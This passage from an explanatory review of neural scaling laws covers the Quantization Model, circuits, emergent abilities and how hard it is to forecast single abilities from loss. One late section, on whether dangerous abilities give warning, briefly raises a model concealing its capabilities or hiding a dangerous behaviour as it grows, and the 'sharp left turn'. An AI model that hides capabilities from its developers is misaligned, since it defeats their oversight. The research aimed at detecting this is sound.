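Some of the stability across data is unexpected under the Quantization Model. If the frequency with which skills are used sets the order in which they are learned, different data mixtures should produce different orders. Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the same project, were trained on different mixtures. Amber's was mainly natural language, while Crystal's contained much more code. The correlation between the two models was still 0.87. Perhaps both mixtures require basic skills in similar proportions,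 or perhaps the difficulty of a skill matters more than its frequency. The study does not separate these explanations.

The similar order also does not show that learning is abrupt. The snapshots were roughly 20 billion training tokens apart, while induction heads form over about 2.5 billion, so a transition that short could easily start and finish between two snapshots. Gradual improvement would also produce a consistent order if some tasks are easier than others. The similar order is still compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues observed in repeated runs. Models trained from two seeds can learn to repeat a sequence at very different times and still both learn it long before multi-step arithmetic.

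Liu and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity while it performed each task and averaged this activity into one list of numbers per task. Composite tasks with similar lists tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers could estimate the curve of a left-out composite task from the curves of the other tasks, and the estimates accounted for 68% to 84% of its variation on average, depending on the model.

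When they used only the simple tasks, the average error in accuracy grew for every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points. The curve often had roughly the right shape but the wrong level. For the 13-billion-parameter model, for example, the simple tasks alone accounted for slightly more of the variation, but the error rose from 10 to 24 points. Combining skills therefore seems to involve some learning beyond the skills themselves, and a list of independent circuits would leave that learning out.

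### Features and parameter components as circuits

All of these methods work from predictions or tasks rather than circuits. As *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* points out, a jump in performance on a task could come from one computation or from several that the network completes together. Measuring $p_k$ and $w_k$ directly would require a way to divide up the network itself.

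The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are appealing candidates for circuits because researchers can easily count how often each one is active. This count only roughly measures how often a circuit is used, since a feature can be active without improving the prediction.

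Counting features is also difficult because their number depends on the size of the dictionary. With a larger dictionary, one feature for numbers may split into separate features for dates and prices. This is called feature splitting, and it can change the apparent exponent. If every feature splits into the same number of equally frequent parts, the exponent stays the same. But suppose that common features split more than rare ones, so that feature $k$ becomes a number of parts proportional to $k^{-c}$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Each part then has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)+c}$, and its new rank $r$ is proportional to $k^{1-c}$. In terms of the new rank,

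$$p(r) \propto r^{-\left(1 + \frac{a}{1-c}\right)}$$

With $a = 0.34$ and $c = 0.5$, the apparent value of $a$ doubles to 0.68, even though the network and the text are the same. A power law in feature frequencies would therefore be convincing only if its exponent stayed the same across dictionaries of different sizes.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite evidence that such dictionaries do not yield one natural set of units, and they divide up the network's parameters instead. Their method looks for components that add up to the original parameters, making each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible for each input. During the search, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output on the current inputs, then trains the most important ones to reproduce the original output without the rest.

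This is closer to what the sum over circuits requires. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be spread over neurons in several layers and still form a single component. Removing that component should make no difference on inputs where the model does not use that knowledge. The share of inputs on which removal matters would estimate $p_k$, and the rise in mean loss after removal would estimate $w_k$.

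So far, Braun and colleagues have tested the method only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms with small errors, even in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons. The amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to settings are obstacles to using it on larger models. The counting problem would probably remain too, because the number of components is affected by how the method balances two demands. Demanding simple components favours splitting them, while demanding few components per input favours merging those that work together.

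### Measurements that would count against the hypothesis

A model with enough circuits can fit any single loss curve, so a fair test has to limit the number of circuits in advance. Suppose researchers record the loss on 10,000 tokens at 100 snapshots of a training run, which gives a million measurements, and allow 50 circuits in total and at most three per token. The model then has 50 dates at which circuits appear, plus a starting loss, a choice of three circuits and three gains for each token. It has to fit a million measurements with about 70,000 numbers, so it could easily fail.

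The natural alternative is a model that shares components in the same way but lets each one grow gradually. Researchers could fit both models to half of the tokens, hold the timing of the components fixed, and see which model better predicts the curves of the other half. If the gradual model kept predicting better as the number of circuits increased and the snapshots came closer together, that would count strongly against all-or-nothing learning. A small advantage for the gradual model in closely spaced snapshots would mean little, because every real circuit takes some time to form.

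Repeated runs would provide another test. Researchers could pick tokens that appear to be monogenic in one set of runs, then measure their losses in ten new runs of a size where about half should have learned the circuit. Each token's losses should split into a high group and a low group, since all ten would fall in the same group only 0.2% of the time. If the losses for most of the selected tokens instead clustered around a single intermediate value, the apparent steps would have been noise or gradual improvement. The test needs separate runs because a search through millions of curves can find some that look like steps by chance.

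The additive formula needs a separate test, because circuits could form abruptly without having fixed weights in the sum. Researchers could remove two candidate components separately and then together. If the circuits are additive, the rise in loss from removing both equals the sum of the separate rises. The formula would fail if the joint rise differed greatly from this sum for most pairs of important components.

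## Predicting when a particular ability will appear

Suppose a language model's loss is a sum over circuits, and a developer can predict the next model's loss almost exactly. This prediction determines the total weight of the circuits the next model will add. But many different sets of circuits have the same total weight, so the prediction doesn't determine whether the model will learn a particular circuit, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

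### How little the loss depends on one circuit

An ability such as spotting a rare kind of security flaw in code might help with one token in ten million and lower the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. Its weight would then be $3 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. If the developer expects the loss to fall by 0.05 nats, give or take 0.005, the expected fall equals the combined weight of about 170,000 such circuits, and the uncertainty equals that of about 17,000. Measuring the mean loss after training would hardly help show whether the ability had appeared, because a test set of 10 million tokens would contain one relevant token on average, and 37% of such sets would contain none.

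For independent circuits, we can calculate how much the loss of a run reveals about a single circuit. Among runs of the same size, the squared correlation between the two is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(L, X_k)^2 = \frac{w_k^2\,q_k(1-q_k)}{\sum_j w_j^2\,q_j(1-q_j)}$$

This is circuit $k$'s share of the variance in the loss. The shares add up to 1, so the average share falls as the number of circuits grows. If ten thousand equal circuits are on the frontier, each has a share of 0.01%, and knowing the exact loss of a run would remove only 0.01% of the variance in whether the run learned a given circuit.

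Larger models usually have a lower loss and a higher probability of having learned any given circuit. Loss therefore helps to predict an ability if the forecaster already knows roughly the loss at which it appears, but that value cannot be determined from the loss curve alone.

A circuit's weight also has little to do with how much people care about it. The ability in the example above would matter a great deal to anyone who runs a vulnerable server, but it is almost never needed to predict ordinary text. Some abilities may have almost no weight at all, such as adding 40-digit numbers in networks trained only on shorter sums.

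### Circuits that help with the same prediction

The sum over circuits gives each circuit a fixed gain on each token. When several circuits supply evidence about the same token, it is more natural to add their contributions to the log-odds of the answer. If a model gives an answer probability $p$, the answer's odds are $p/(1-p)$ and its log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, two pieces of evidence that are independent once the answer is known each multiply the odds by a factor, so each adds a term to the log-odds.

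If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and two circuits each give odds of 100 to 1, together they give 10,000 to 1, an error of about 1 in 10,000. A third such circuit reduces the error to about 1 in a million. A network can combine the circuits' evidence by adding their contributions to a token's score, because raising the score by a constant multiplies the token's odds by a constant.

These errors apply only to examples on which the circuits agree. A well-calibrated circuit that gives odds of 100 to 1 is wrong on one in 101 examples. Two such circuits therefore disagree on about 2% of examples, where their combined odds are even. The mean loss in the table includes those examples.

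| Circuits learned | Error where all of them agree | Mean loss over all examples (nats) | Gain from the latest circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.693 | |
| 1 | 1 in 101 | 0.056 | 0.638 |
| 2 | About 1 in 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| 3 | About 1 in a million | 0.0016 | 0.013 |

Any of the three circuits could be learned first, and whichever is first lowers the loss about 50 times as much as the third. None of them has a fixed weight $w_k$, so the additive formula fails on these examples.

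The additive formula works much better for tokens that the model predicts poorly. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01%, and two circuits each multiply its odds by ten. The loss falls from 9.21 to 6.91 to 4.62 nats, so the two circuits reduce it by almost equal amounts, 2.30 and 2.29 nats. Poorly predicted tokens supplied most of the mean loss in the Pythia models, so the formula may describe the mean loss fairly well even though it fails on easy tokens.

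Real circuits can depart from both rules. Networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, do seem to run several parallel circuits and add their scores. But two circuits for ordinary text may rely on the same clue, in which case adding their log-odds would count it twice.

An ability is more likely to appear when any one of several circuits is enough to support it. If a task needs only one of three circuits, and a run learns each independently with probability 0.5, then 87.5% of runs can do the task. If the task needs all three, only 12.5% can.

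### Tasks that need every circuit

If a task needs $n$ circuits and a run learns each one independently with probability $q$, it learns them all with probability $q^n$. For ten circuits, this is 0.1% at $q = 0.5$, 35% at $q = 0.9$ and 90% at $q = 0.99$. The probability of learning all ten rises most steeply when the run is already almost certain to learn each one.

Suppose the odds of learning each circuit are proportional to the model's parameter count and are even at one billion parameters.

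| Parameters | Runs that learn a given circuit | Runs that learn all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 9% | Practically none |
| 1 billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 91% | 39% |
| 100 billion | 99% | 91% |

The last column looks like an emergent ability, although each circuit's learning probability rises gradually with size. Most of the effect is a delay. The ten-circuit task reaches 50% at 14 billion parameters instead of one billion. Its rise is also steeper but still gradual, taking a 24-fold increase in size to go from 10% to 90%, compared with an 81-fold increase for a single circuit.

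Dependence between circuits affects this prediction more than it affects the mean loss. If a run has a 90% chance of learning each of ten circuits, its chance of learning all ten can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if every run learns either all ten or none, and 0% if every run misses exactly one. Knowing the mean loss and every $q_k$ exactly would not narrow this range.

Small errors in estimating $q$ also compound. If the true value is 0.95 and the forecaster estimates 0.90, the forecast for ten independent circuits is 35% when it should be 60%.

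In these examples, $q$ is the probability that a run learns a circuit, and $q^n$ is the expected fraction of runs that learn all $n$ circuits. A single run either has all ten circuits or lacks at least one. The same formula can apply within one model if $q$ is instead the probability of getting each step of an answer right. The model's score can then rise steeply as its steps become more reliable.

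### Jumps that come from the scoring

This second use of the formula is the basis of the best-known challenge to emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power law, so that the probability of getting a token right is $\exp(-(N_c/N)^{\alpha})$. If an answer has $T$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, its accuracy is approximately

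$$A(N) \approx \exp\left(-T\,(N_c/N)^{\alpha}\right)$$

For a five-token answer, raising the probability of getting each token right from 50% to 80% to 95% raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens, a measure that gives partial credit, falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in proportion to the error per token.

The formula also implies that $-\ln A$ is a power law in $N$, so even the harsh score would be predictable if researchers could measure it in small models. They often can't, because the tests are too short. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% gets every answer wrong on 90% of 100-question tests and appears to lack the ability.

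Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. A larger test set showed that every model was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

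The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under either exact match, which requires the model's answer to match the correct one exactly, or multiple-choice grading, which gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing the scoring rule.

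The argument is strong for arithmetic, though the evidence for smoothness is weaker than the evidence for the effect of scoring. The arithmetic tests used four model sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next. A sudden improvement inside that gap would look the same as a gradual one. The 92% figure would also mean less if most BIG-Bench tests used those two rules. And the formula assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others, which the researchers acknowledge is false.

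The explanation from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also conflicts with the sum over circuits at a deeper level. They assume that the loss on one task follows a curve similar to the power law for the mean loss over all kinds of text, whereas all-or-nothing learning implies that the loss on a narrow enough task should drop abruptly. Both explanations can be right about different tasks. When a long answer must match exactly to be scored as correct, accuracy would rise steeply whether or not the underlying circuits form abruptly.

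Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps but that other discontinuities remain, including repeated runs splitting into two groups.

### Right and wrong answers that improve together

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. But they called a lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because many emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick an option. On three tasks with written answers, performance also jumped under scoring rules that give partial credit.

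On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's scores stayed near chance up to about 27 billion parameters, while its loss on the correct answer improved. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent visibly where the scores began to rise sharply, so the scoring method does not fully explain the change.

The result was more surprising on the three multiple-choice tasks, where the average log-probability of the correct option rose as the models grew, but so did that of the wrong options. At some size the two averages diverged, and the scores then rose substantially. One of the tasks had only 32 questions, so chance alone could move a score by 8 or 9 percentage points.

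Loss can fall on both the right and wrong options, even though their probabilities add up to 1, because larger models give less extreme probabilities, as Wei and colleagues explain. Suppose a small model gives 99% to one of two options, chosen at random, and 1% to the other. Its mean loss on the correct option is 2.31 nats. A larger model that gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss is 70% lower, but both models are right half of the time, the same as random guessing.

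The Brier score has the same weakness. In this example, the mean squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Some of the smooth progress beneath a flat score may therefore be a decline in overconfidence that would have happened even if the ability had never appeared. A forecaster needs to predict the size at which right and wrong options separate, and Wei and colleagues found no straightforward way to do this.

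### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

The researchers who made the scoring argument later showed, with others, that a continuous score is not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The steps are:

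1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert this into a probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of the available options, so that the options add up to 1.
4. Give a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

For each question, they calculated the correlation between the result of each step and the amount of computation used in training. On the ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 did not change rank correlations because it preserves the order of the models. After step 3, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 reduced the correlations further. Replacing step 4 with the Brier score did not restore the correlation lost at step 3.

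A forecast of the correct option's probability is not enough to predict whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly, because the answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Suppose the correct one of four options has a probability of 40%. The model answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but incorrectly if nearly all of it is on one of them.

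Averaging over questions does not solve the problem, however many questions there are. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40% and its closest rival 35% on each of 100 questions, so it gets them all right. If the rival then gains 10 points on half of the questions and loses 10 on the other half, while the correct option stays at 40%, the score drops from 100% to 50%. The gains and losses cancel in the rival's average probability but not in the score, because each question has a threshold: the correct option must be ahead of its rival. This problem is separate from the correlated circuits that keep a sum from averaging out.

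Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as computation increased, in line with the LaMDA results. This may be because a circuit that recognises the answer must be a metal raises the probability of both "copper" and "iron", and only a more specific circuit separates them. If so, a forecaster could model each wrong option as well as the right one. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether such forecasts would work.

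Their measure is also a correlation, not a forecasting error. A correlation of 0.75 means that a score broadly rises or falls with computation, but a forecast based on that trend could still be far off for the next model.

### Forecasts of a single ability

Knowing what kind of task an ability involves does not help much in predicting when it will appear. Wei and colleagues classified 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds were emergent. Arithmetic, the standard example of emergence, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. The size at which an ability appears in one family of models is also a poor guide to when it will appear in another. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA did so at 68 billion, with about five times as much training computation.

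One remedy is to use pretraining loss in place of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores on three BIG-Bench tasks against the loss of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points in training. The curves had a clear tipping point. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues claim that such abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a threshold.

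If models of different sizes reach the tipping point at the same loss, researchers can train a small model for long enough to find the loss at which a larger one will acquire the ability. It would also suggest that models learn circuits in a similar order, since otherwise two models with the same loss could have different circuits. But at least one model has to pass the tipping point before anyone knows where it is, so this method can't predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

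Recent attempts to predict parts of a model from other parts have had mixed results. Liu, Sun and colleagues' estimates for composite tasks used measurements from the same training run, yet were off by 10 to 24 percentage points on average for their largest model. A forecast for a model not yet trained would be based on less evidence. The square law for when induction heads form is closer to a real forecast, but it concerns a known circuit in a simplified transformer.

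Average performance across many benchmarks is easier to predict than performance on one. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others that found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in individual ones, as we would expect if the errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. The clearer average does not help someone who cares about only one benchmark.

### What a forecast from use frequencies would need

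If networks learn circuits in order of how often they are used, as Michaud and colleagues assume, a forecaster could in principle predict when an ability will appear from the training data instead of earlier models. Suppose models learn a typical circuit after about 10,000 uses. A circuit that helps with one token in a million would then appear after about 10 billion tokens of training, and one that helps with one token in 100 million would appear after about a trillion.

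Such a forecast depends on counting the circuit's uses correctly, which is harder than searching for a phrase. A circuit for carrying digits helps with sums, but perhaps also with prices, dates and page numbers. A count of written-out sums would then be too low. With a frequency exponent of $1.34$ (the value of $1+a$ that fits the original Chinchilla results), underestimating the frequency by a factor of 3 makes the forecast of the data required 3 times too high and the forecast of the number of parameters about 2.3 times too high.

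The forecaster also needs to know how learning time depends on frequency. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments, learning time grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $1/p_k$. If the same held for the two circuits above, the model would learn the rarer one after about 420 billion tokens, not a trillion. Differences in difficulty between circuits would add further errors, as would circuits that can be learned only after a prerequisite.

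An ability that needs several circuits appears only once the last of them has been learned. Suppose the forecast for each of ten circuits is typically off by a factor of 2 in either direction, independently of the others. The geometric mean of the last circuit's arrival time would then be 2.9 times the forecast for a single circuit. A forecast based on the typical circuit's date would therefore be systematically too early.

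Finally, predicting when an ability will appear requires knowing which circuits it needs. Nam and colleagues knew this for the five parity skills they predicted successfully because it was part of the design, but nobody knows which circuits an ability like planning a long project needs.

### Whether dangerous abilities would give warning

In 2022, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, debated whether gradual changes in the loss would precede abrupt changes in behaviour. One argument was that smooth curves of log-probability are good evidence of smooth changes inside the model, and that the abruptness lies in behaviour or in how researchers evaluate it. If so, developers could watch those curves for early signs of a dangerous ability.

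This works best for tasks like arithmetic, where researchers can measure the probability of the correct answer. It is much less clear what to measure for abilities such as concealing one's capabilities or hacking a computer chip's firmware. A contributor suggested looking for trends that reverse. If the probability of a dangerous behaviour rises steadily with model size and then starts to fall, the model may have become safer, but it may also have begun to hide the behaviour.

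The mean loss cannot reliably predict when an ability will appear, because the ability may contribute less than a millionth of a nat to it. But developers who treated every improvement in a targeted loss as a warning would get many false alarms. The LaMDA results show that the probability of correct answers can improve for a long time without bringing the model any closer to choosing them.

The value of a warning also depends on how capable models are when their alignment first fails. The debate was connected to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment with its developers' aims. If this first happened in weak models, developers could study the failures while they were still harmless, but they might not get that chance if it first happened at around human level.

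A related proposal, *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, would change the training itself. Developers would sort examples into groups, such as arithmetic problems and computer code, and minimise the sum of the squares of the groups' average losses. Squaring gives the worst groups the most weight, so a small improvement in a group with a loss of 4 nats counts four times as much as the same improvement in a group with a loss of 1 nat. The hope is that no ability would lag far behind the rest and then catch up suddenly.

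The calculations for a single circuit suggest that this would only partly work. A larger weight would speed up the learning of a two-part circuit but would not remove its plateau. Grouping would also reduce the differences in frequency that make circuits form at different times during training. If many circuits then formed at about the same time, the total loss could become less smooth.

The proposal's author thought a more immediate difficulty was that developers would have to foresee the abilities they are worried about to define the groups. One solution would be to group examples automatically by the similarity of their gradients, much as Michaud and colleagues later did to look for circuits. But the author knew of no principled way to choose the number of groups.

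In the comments, a reader objected that abilities transfer between tasks, so controlling the loss on each group might not control what emerges from their combination. The author replied that if task Z consists of doing X and then Y, the probability of success at Z should be roughly the probability of success at X times that at Y, which rises only a little more sharply than either. This is right for two steps. If the success rate of each step rises from 50% to 90%, the success rate at Z rises from 25% to 81%. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the overall success rate from 0.1% to 35%.

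Even then, tests of the individual steps would give warning. When a ten-step task succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each step already succeeds about half the time. Developers would need to know the steps and have a test for each. The approach also fails if the last missing piece is a circuit that forms abruptly, because scores on the other nine tests could be excellent for a long time while the task remained impossible.

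The reader also warned that rebalancing the data might suppress general abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, but that a little further training on ordinary text might bring them back. A developer could then release a model that seemed incapable of something dangerous, and the first person to retrain it would restore the ability. The author accepted that the approach was brittle and would probably reduce performance too much for competing developers to adopt it.

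## Other explanations of the same power law

Forecasting an ability from how often text requires it makes sense only if networks learn separate circuits. The power law in the loss is weak evidence that they do, because several other mechanisms also produce a power law, including some that involve no circuits.

### Finer approximation of a smooth function

Suppose a network has to learn a quantity that varies smoothly with $d$ others, as the temperature in a room varies with position. A crude approximation divides the space into small cubes and uses one constant value in each. Cubes of side $s$ require $N = s^{-d}$ values, and the error inside a cube is roughly proportional to $s$, so the squared error falls as $N^{-2/d}$. If the value can slope within each cube, the error shrinks to about $s^2$, and

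$$L \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that networks scale in this way, with $N$ as the number of parameters. Many networks do compute piecewise linear functions, and for small errors the cross-entropy above its floor also grows as the square of the error. The dimension $d$ is the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. It can be far smaller than the number of input values. For example, photographs of one object on a turntable may each have a million pixels but vary in only one way.

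With $d = 12$, the exponent is 1/3, close to Chinchilla's parameter exponent. Halving the side of every cube takes 4,096 times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16. This power law holds even if every part of the data is equally common.

The theory is testable because researchers can measure $d$ separately. To do this, Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity in a network's last hidden layer and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is at least twice as far away as the nearest for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for about one point in a thousand.

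They trained networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and $4/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the parameter exponent, closely matched the measured dimension. In another test, the teacher was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the part with the larger dimension, as the theory predicts for a network that approximates each part separately. Small image classifiers also fitted the formula quite well.

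The match for language is poor. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The theory allows this because $4/d$ is only a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher when a function has simple structure and is easier to approximate. But a limit so far below the measured exponent does not explain its value. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for reducible loss widens the gap, since it implies a dimension of only 12. The conversion from exponent to dimension is also uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses $2/\alpha$, which halves every estimate, and treats the results as orders of magnitude.

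A similar argument applies to data, where a network interpolates between training examples. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found that merging image categories into broader ones did not change the data exponent. They suggest that networks may mostly learn the structure of the images, and less about the particular task.

### Modes that a linear model learns in order

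A linear model multiplies fixed features by adjustable weights and adds up the results. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained in the standard way behaves like such a model, and its training becomes a form of kernel regression.

We can choose the features so that they are uncorrelated over the data. They are then called modes, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the mean square of mode $k$. If the correct weight for every mode is 1 and the current weight is $x_k$, gradient flow from zero gives

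$$L = \frac12\sum_k \lambda_k(1-x_k)^2, \qquad \frac{dx_k}{dt} = \lambda_k(1-x_k), \qquad L(t) = \frac12\sum_k \lambda_k\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}$$

This is the expected error of Hutter's memorising learner, with $\lambda_k$ replacing $p_k$, $2t$ replacing $D$, and an extra factor of one half. If the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-(1+a)}$, the loss falls as $t^{-a/(1+a)}$. A model that can represent only the first $N$ modes has a remaining loss proportional to $N^{-a}$. These are the Quantization Model's exponents for training steps and parameters, but here every mode is learned gradually.

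Two assumptions of the Quantization Model also follow from the linear model. The loss is exactly a sum because the modes are uncorrelated, even when an example depends on several of them. Gradient descent learns larger modes first because it changes their weights faster. The power law still has to come from the data, but researchers can compute the eigenvalues before training, whereas nobody can list how often a language model uses each of its circuits. Bahri and colleagues also relate the decay of the eigenvalues to the dimension of the data, which connects this explanation to smooth approximation.

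The prediction for limited data is different. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived learning curves for kernel regression from the eigenvalues, and Simon and colleagues later described the result as a budget. Each mode is learned to a degree between 0 and 1, and without regularisation these degrees add up to the number of training examples:

$$\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa} = D$$

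The constant $\kappa$ is the value that satisfies the equation. With $D$ examples, the model learns roughly the first $D$ modes, so the data exponent is $a$, the same as for parameters. This exponent is larger than the Quantization Model's $a/(1+a)$ because every example carries information about every mode, while an example in the Quantization Model helps the model learn only one circuit.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu accepts this reasoning for linear models with squared error but argues that language models behave differently. Fixed features also cannot explain plateaus, or circuits such as induction heads that a network has to learn. Kernel regression shows that the same exponents can arise without circuits, but it is less useful as a description of a transformer.

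### Clusters that a network approximates smoothly

Separate parts and smooth approximation can occur together. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines them using percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points are connected at random. In Brill's model, the points are possible inputs on a high-dimensional grid, and two neighbours are connected if one function gives the right output for both. Brill treats the connections as random because the input format has no particular relation to the structure of the task.

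If connections are sparse, the data fall into many separate clusters, each with its own function to learn. Above a critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and the problem becomes the one Sharma and Kaplan describe. Brill argues that useful datasets lie near the critical density, because far below it a network could only memorise, and far above it the function would depend on too many variables at once.

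Clusters at the critical density have a dimension of 4, so a piecewise linear network approximates each one with an error proportional to $n^{-1}$, where $n$ is the capacity it uses for that cluster. Brill calculates that the $k$-th largest cluster has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$, which corresponds to $a = 1$. The loss depends on how many clusters the network has learned if they are easy to approximate, as in the Quantization Model, and on how well it approximates the largest ones if they are hard. Piecewise linear networks are on the border between these cases.

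The value of $a$ depends on how the clusters are ranked. Brill ranks them by the probability that a random *point* belongs to a cluster of at least a given size. Counting each cluster once would make size proportional to $k^{-2/3}$, which falls too slowly to give the loss a power law of this kind. Brill's simulations could not reveal the difference, because they grew each cluster from a starting point, which favours large clusters as choosing a random point does.

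The simulated losses matched the predicted curves over 50 random datasets. But the learner was a form of nearest-neighbour regression that was given each point's cluster, so the test checks the calculation, not whether neural networks or text behave this way.

The comparison with language models is also inconclusive. The predicted parameter exponent is 1, far above Chinchilla's 0.35, but Brill suggests that capacity may grow with a network's width instead of its parameter count, which would lower the prediction to 0.387. The predicted data exponent is 0.5, and the measured one is 0.37. Brill takes this gap to mean that more efficient learning is possible. Because the theory describes the best possible learner, it is hard to refute with measurements of slower ones.

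### Averaging many estimates of the same quantity

A network might also improve by computing the same thing many times. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute $x^2$ from $x$. Because there is one input variable, smooth approximation predicts that the loss falls as $N^{-4}$, where $N$ is now the number of hidden neurons. With one common type of neuron, the loss fell as $N^{-4}$ at first and then as $N^{-1}$. With a smoother type, it fell as $N^{-1}$ throughout.

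The researchers found pairs of mirror-image neurons that could approximate $x^2$ by themselves. They call these pairs lottery tickets, a name for small subnetworks that perform well alone, and propose that a wide network averages many of them. If $n$ tickets have errors of equal size $e$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the squared error of their average is

$$\frac{e^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

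For independent errors this is $e^2/n$, the usual result for the mean of repeated measurements.

The same expression appeared in the variance of the loss over equal circuits, where averaging over different circuits brings each run closer to the mean loss without changing that mean. Here, averaging estimates of the same quantity lowers the mean loss itself. In both cases, even a weak correlation limits the benefit.

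Liu and Tegmark trained 1,000 networks at each width. The losses formed several separate peaks for narrow networks but only one for wide networks. The researchers then used the losses of half-width networks to estimate the loss from combining two of them. A network with two neurons did much better than this estimate, so its neurons must cooperate. Networks with 20 or 40 neurons only matched the estimate, as expected if extra width just adds more subnetworks, or "lottery tickets," to the average.

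If a language model's width and depth grow together, its width is proportional to the cube root of its parameter count, so an error inversely proportional to width gives a parameter exponent of 1/3. Liu and Tegmark note that this is close to Chinchilla's 0.34 but may be a coincidence. For some other functions, such as $x^4$, the loss seemed to level off, possibly because all the tickets shared an error that averaging cannot remove. Networks with 10, 30 and 50 neurons also appeared to contain only one, two and three independent tickets, respectively. Liu and Tegmark have since added a note to the paper saying that the theory is questionable, though the experimental results stand.

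### Exponents set by the design of the network

Yizhou Liu and colleagues trace the power law to features that nearly all language models share. Liu combines three mechanisms in one formula:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

Here $m$ is the width, meaning how many numbers represent each token, $\ell$ is the number of layers, and $\tau$ is training time weighted by the learning rate.

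The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. One measure of this interference, the squared cosine between two random directions in $m$ dimensions, averages $1/m$. The depth term comes from averaging. If successive layers make similar small corrections with partly independent errors, the combined error falls as $1/\ell$. If width and depth grow in a fixed ratio, the two terms together fall as $N^{-1/3}$.

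The time term comes from softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities. A softmax can give a nearly certain answer only if the scores are large. Let $\beta$ be their typical size. Inputs on which the two best scores nearly tie remain uncertain, and the share of such inputs shrinks as $1/\beta$, so the loss does too. Gradient descent raises $\beta$ in proportion to the slope of the loss:

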